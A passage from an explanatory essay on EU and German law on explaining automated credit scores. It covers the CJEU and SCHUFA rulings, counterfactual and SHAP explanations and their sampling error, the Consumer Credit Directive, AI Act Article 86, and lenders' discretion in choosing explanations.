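- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these details. Such a list could reveal randomness as well as errors, for instance if two people with identical data had different scores.

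The CJEU held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A lender that gave Alice its code, her data and the seed would not have explained its decision, even though she could then reproduce it exactly.

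The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. An explanation of a smoother substitute model, or of the average of many retrained models, would describe a procedure the lender didn't apply to her. The CJEU also held that if the two results differed, the company had to explain the difference.

### How different data would have changed the result

According to paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient, for profiling like CK's, to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU left the decision to the national court, so a lender can't assume that a counterfactual will always be enough.

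The search for counterfactuals may be random even when the model makes no random draws. In the earlier recourse example, Alice scored −1 under model B and needed −0.67. She would have passed if her debt-to-income ratio had been 0.6 standard deviations better, or if her income had been 0.74 standard deviations higher. A search that starts from random points might return the first change on one run and the second on the next.

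Both statements would be true, but a true counterfactual can be incomplete. If the lender mentioned only her income, Alice would not learn that paying off debts could also have helped.

A SHAP attribution doesn't show how much any feature would have to change. For a model with curves or interactions, Alice could not calculate that change from the attributions, even if they contained no sampling error.

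Retraining does not make the counterfactual false, because the CJEU's wording, "would have led" to another result, refers to the past decision. The statement about Alice's debts remains true of model B after the lender switches to model A. However, it may be poor advice for a later application, and the judgment does not require the lender to honour it then.

A random draw in the decision is harder to deal with. In the earlier lending example, a higher income would have got Alice the loan with a probability of 43% if the draw stayed the same and 60% with a new draw. The judgment doesn't specify which comparison to make.

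Whether an explanation is sufficient depends largely on what counts as the "result". The CJEU's example is a credit profile. A credit bureau that calculates scores without random draws can say exactly how different data would have changed Alice's score, even if a bank later uses that score in a lottery. But the bank has to explain the refusal, and a court might not accept an accurate description of her chances and the draw as an account of what would have led to a different result.

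### The SCHUFA judgments

In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) writes that the CJEU's rulings had little immediate effect on German civil courts and describes the courts' approach as mostly "business as usual". On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA.

Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one of them. In October 2023 a man received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent its customers about him in the previous twelve months. Each came with an estimated probability that he would meet his obligations and a set of risk ratings for different types of data. For enquiries from the same bank, the probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why.

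*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the written judgments that the data used for the scores include past payment defaults, recent credit applications, current borrowing, the length of the credit history and general details such as date of birth. SCHUFA compares a person's data with statistical groups of people who had similar records in the past. The parties disagree about how much each type of data contributes to the scores.

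The Federal Court held that, if the right to an explanation applies, a list of data types with ratings from "++" downwards is not enough. SCHUFA must explain the criteria it uses to set each rating and how it weighs the data types against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. Like the CJEU, the court did not require the formula or every step of the calculation.

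Trade secrecy gives SCHUFA less protection than before. In 2014 the Federal Court treated the score formula and the weightings as trade secrets (Blasek 2025, conference slides). It has now rejected the general objection that explaining the weighting would reveal a secret. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that considers particular information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

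### What went back to Dresden

SCHUFA nevertheless won its appeals. The Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden Higher Regional Court's judgments that had gone against the bureau, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the Dresden court must hear all four cases again.

The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether a score had harmed the claimant. The Federal Court disagreed. It considers calculating a score an automated decision, but the right to an explanation applies only if another company relied heavily on that score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Dresden court must now examine this for each score. The "base score" may fall outside the right, because SCHUFA says it calculates that score only for the person's own information.

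Few applicants can prove how a bank reached its decision, so the Federal Court requires them to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or a related one, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had required applicants to show more.

This is a rule about evidence, so it doesn't show that a better score would have saved the contract. If a bank had refused Alice after a lottery, a bureau might try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the draw caused the refusal. That argument looks weak if the score set her odds, because the draw alone would not explain why she faced a 70% chance of refusal.

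Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but criticizes the court for giving people a full explanation only after they have suffered harm. This restriction also makes unstable explanations harder to find, because people who haven't been refused can't request explanations and compare them.

The claimants also have to rewrite two of their requests. The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft* (roughly, how informative it is). The Federal Court found both phrases too vague. Blasek's slides contain very similar phrases, apparently taken from an earlier draft law on scoring that lapsed before parliament passed it.

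The court added that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to an explanation of a score's *Aussagekraft* (informative value), because the right of access doesn't cover the scientific soundness of a scoring model. Alice therefore probably can't use the GDPR to find out whether a model retrained with another seed would have scored her differently. The same reasoning doesn't clearly apply to the sampling error in her explanation, because a large error could mean that the explanation doesn't describe what the bureau did.

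### Could a sampled attribution be enough?

An attribution alone would probably not satisfy the Federal Court, even if it were exact. It describes how Alice's data contributed to one score, but the court also wants the criteria behind the ratings. A bureau could still include attributions in its explanation to show which types of data mattered most in her case.

Suppose it gave the worst rating to any type of data that raised the estimated risk of default by more than 0.05. The exact attribution of Alice's payment record is 0.055, and a single run of the explainer estimates it with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.01. The estimate falls below 0.05 in $\Phi(-0.5)\approx31\%$ of runs, and the record gets a milder rating than it should. With 100 times as many samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.001 and the chance of a wrong rating drops to less than one in a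 million.

A sampled attribution could therefore be accurate enough for the European standard if its error is too small to change what the applicant learns from it. Alice's original SHAP explanations were not accurate enough, because two runs gave entirely different reasons.

If a bureau sent Alice both lists, it would arguably have to explain why they differ. The two courts dealt with differing scores, not with two explanations of the same score. But the CJEU regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right, and Alice can't sensibly contest a decision when she has two incompatible accounts of it. The bureau could answer that its software estimates the attributions from random samples, but she might then reasonably ask why it had not used more samples.

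Random sampling would be hard to justify for a model with few inputs. In spring 2026 SCHUFA began to introduce a new score with 12 criteria, which form only 4,096 groups in the Shapley calculation. Blasek puts the number of criteria behind the six older industry scores at more than 250. If a single score used 250 criteria, the number of groups would have 76 digits. Even then, a model that simply adds points for each criterion would need no sampling.

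### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only when software alone made the decision. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), whose rules member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, is broader but covers only consumer credit. If a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. That intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review its decision.

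A lender therefore can't avoid this duty by having an employee approve the software's result. It also can't simply refer the applicant to a credit bureau, because the lender itself must give the explanation. The Directive doesn't say how precise an explanation must be. But if the program made a random draw, a lender that has to describe how automated processing affected its decision would have difficulty justifying leaving the draw out.

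Germany added a rule on scoring, section 37a, to its data protection law, and it took effect on the same day. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty but said the draft of early 2026 did not achieve it, and objected in particular to a ban on using address data. In the earlier example, a language model raises Alice's risk of refusal because of her postcode but never mentions it. Under such a ban, this omission would conceal unlawful processing as well as make the explanation incomplete.

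Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides a further right. People affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation from the organization that used the AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. Bordt and colleagues examined an earlier draft, which required high-risk systems to be transparent to the organizations that used them, and found no general duty to explain.

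Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the main requirements for high-risk systems, so later amendments may have changed that date. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds less in consumer lending than in fields such as recruitment.

### Explanations from an interested party

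Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation computed after a decision can't settle a dispute between a lender and an applicant. In cooperative settings, such as finding faults in a model, everyone wants the most useful explanation, but a lender and a rejected applicant have conflicting interests. The applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the lender has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

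People can often trust each other's explanations because they deal with each other repeatedly, and a false explanation would damage that trust. But a loan applicant may receive only one explanation from a lender and have no way to test it.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for its output, which makes the lender's motives matter more. Without tampering with any of the methods, the lender can influence the explanation by choosing the explainer, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model's boundary between acceptance and refusal.

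They illustrate this with a boosted-tree model that used 12 features to predict people's incomes. They explained the same prediction with two versions of SHAP, with LIME and with DiCE, which starts from counterfactuals. Exact SHAP gave a large role to the first feature, but DiCE ranked the ninth feature as most important. The results differ because the methods define importance differently, so they would still differ if every calculation were exact. If the lender can also choose freely among random runs, it has even more discretion.

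The argument is convincing as a warning against letting a lender choose its method after seeing the results, but less convincing against explanations in general. Once someone else has fixed the model, the explainer and the reference data, only one set of Shapley values is correct. Similarly, if the model is deterministic, the claim that Alice would have passed with a certain income is either true or false, whatever the lender's motives. The United States rules reduce lenders' discretion somewhat by describing two acceptable methods, whereas the European judgments leave the choice of method open.

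Bordt and colleagues would often prefer to test a model's decisions directly. The earlier postcode test does this, since it doesn't rely on the lender's account of its reasons. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give a lender any discretion, it should forbid complex models for lending and require ones that people can understand directly.

### Seeds, repeated runs and experts

Disclosing the seed can reduce the suspicion that a lender picked a convenient run, but only if the lender committed to the seed before seeing any results, as in the lottery scheme described earlier. Disclosure does not affect any of the other choices that Bordt and colleagues describe.

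Rerunning a lender's explainer can help show whether the lender picked a convenient run. Suppose an expert does this and finds that Alice's savings come first in 95% of runs and her checking account in 5%, but her letter names the checking account. A lender that ran the explainer once and reported the result honestly would send that letter one time in 20, so her case alone is weak evidence that the lender picked the run. If the expert found the same pattern in all of five refusals, the chance of an honest lender producing it would be about one in three million. In either case, the lender should correct the letters.

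A court-appointed expert could also investigate the lender's choice of explainer and reference group. Under the CJEU's approach to trade secrets, the lender can't keep this information from the court simply by calling it secret. In trade-secret cases, EU law already requires that courts be able to restrict access to documents and hearings and to publish judgments with the confidential passages removed.

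The expert could also calculate the attributions exactly or check each counterfactual, given access to the model and the reference data. A court could order a bureau to state what the score would have been without each item of data, or without a group of similar items where removing only one makes no difference. Such an explanation needs no random sampling if the score is deterministic.

Expert evidence is a slow and expensive way to challenge a single refusal. CK won her case in October 2019, but the CJEU didn't clarify what the company had to explain to her until more than five years later, in a dispute over €10 a month. A data protection authority could instead test a bureau's explainer once on behalf of everyone the bureau scores. The GDPR already lets the authority demand all the information it needs for the test.
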